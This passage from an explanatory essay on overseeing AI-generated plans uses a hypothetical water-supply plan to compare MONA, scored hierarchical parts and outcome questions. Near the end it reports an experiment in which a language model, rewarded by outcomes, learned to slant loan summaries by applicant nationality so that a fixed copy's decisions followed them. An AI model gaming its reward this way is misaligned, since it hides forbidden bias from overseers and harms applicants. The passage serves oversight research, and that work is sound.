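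In the water plan, MONA would remove the AI's incentive to set up a harmful combination, but it would not prevent an accidental one. If no overseer knows that the disinfectant dissolves the lining, both steps will look useful, and the AI may propose both even though it gains nothing from the poison.

### When scores for the parts are enough

The officials might hope to judge the plan in parts short enough to understand. Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, examine when this works. In their mathematical model, people can judge only outputs below a certain length, so one part of the AI sets a series of goals, such as the arguments of an essay, and other parts work out each goal in detail.

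Yan and Lipton prove that, under certain conditions, numerical scores for the parts are enough to train the AI to produce a nearly optimal whole. The goals must be good, each goal must be reachable from where the previous part ended, and every part must be penalised heavily for failing to reach its goal. If the water plan had ten parts of ten steps, with each step worth up to one point, the whole plan could earn 100 points. The penalty would be at least 200, so a part could never make up for a bad handover with high scores elsewhere. Under these conditions, the shortfalls of the separate parts add up rather than multiply.

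Comparisons are less useful than scores. If the officials say only which of two reservoirs and which of two tariffs is better, the AI learns how to pursue each goal but not whether the region needs a reservoir more than a new tariff. Yan and Lipton prove that no number of such comparisons is always enough, so people may also have to compare whole sets of goals.

People judging the plan could assume that the AI will achieve every goal perfectly, or they could take into account how well it currently performs. The first is easier, but it introduces an error because the AI does not yet perform perfectly. Some of the error depends on the number of comparisons within the plan's parts. To halve that portion, the AI would need 16 times as many of these comparisons if people assumed perfect performance, but four times as many if they judged its actual performance.

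In this model, people score each part from the situation in which it starts, which reflects everything that came before, so they can see how the parts interact. If the officials ask whether the lining would make anyone ill if it were the only step, the answer is "no", but if they ask, "Given steps 1 to 57, will step 58 make anyone ill?", the answer is "yes", because the new disinfectant is already in use. By asking this about each of the 100 steps, they would notice a harmful combination of any size at the step that completes it. They could also find such a step with seven questions by asking whether people would eventually fall ill if the plan stopped after 50 steps, then after 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on.

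However, a person who scores one part of a real plan may not see everything that came before it. When the disinfectant team hands over to the pipe team, it might describe water pressure and cost but not chemistry. The proof assumes a complete description of the situation at each handover. Yan and Lipton also point out that the result can be only as good as the chosen goals.

### Asking only about the result

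The officials can deal with the lining more simply by asking, "Will the tap water make anyone ill because of this plan?" They can get a truthful "yes" without knowing anything about plastics or examining any of the 4,950 pairs, just as one question was enough for the diamond. Asking about the outcome works for combinations of any size, and the officials can find the steps responsible afterwards.

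But the officials must be able to name the bad outcome beforehand. Suppose one step gives every home a water meter that records use by the minute, and another links each bill to a register of residents. The meters alone show when someone in an unnamed household showers or flushes the toilet, and the register alone shows who lives where. Together they let the water company work out which residents are away and who often has guests overnight. Officials who ask only about illness, debt, floods and wetlands will get reassuring answers and miss this loss of privacy.

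The officials could ask about interactions in general, such as "Does the whole plan have any effect that no step would have on its own?" The answer will certainly be "yes", because steps are supposed to work together. A pump, for example, is useless without electricity. As with small steps, the officials could limit the question to large harmful changes in things the region monitors, but that would usually miss harm to privacy, which few regions monitor.

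Farquhar and colleagues found that judging an AI by results can also encourage harmful combinations. In another of their experiments, a language model had to summarise a loan application and then decide whether to approve the loan, without considering the applicant's nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly. When the researchers rewarded each summary according to the decision a fixed copy of the model made after reading it, the model learned to write more or less favourable summaries depending on the applicant's nationality. The fixed copy's decisions followed the tone of the summaries, so the results looked good even though nationality now influenced them.

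The officials might accept the cheapest plan that passes 50 questions about outcomes they have named. If linking the meters to the register saves money, they are then more likely to end up with a plan that links the two than if they had chosen at random among the plans that passed.
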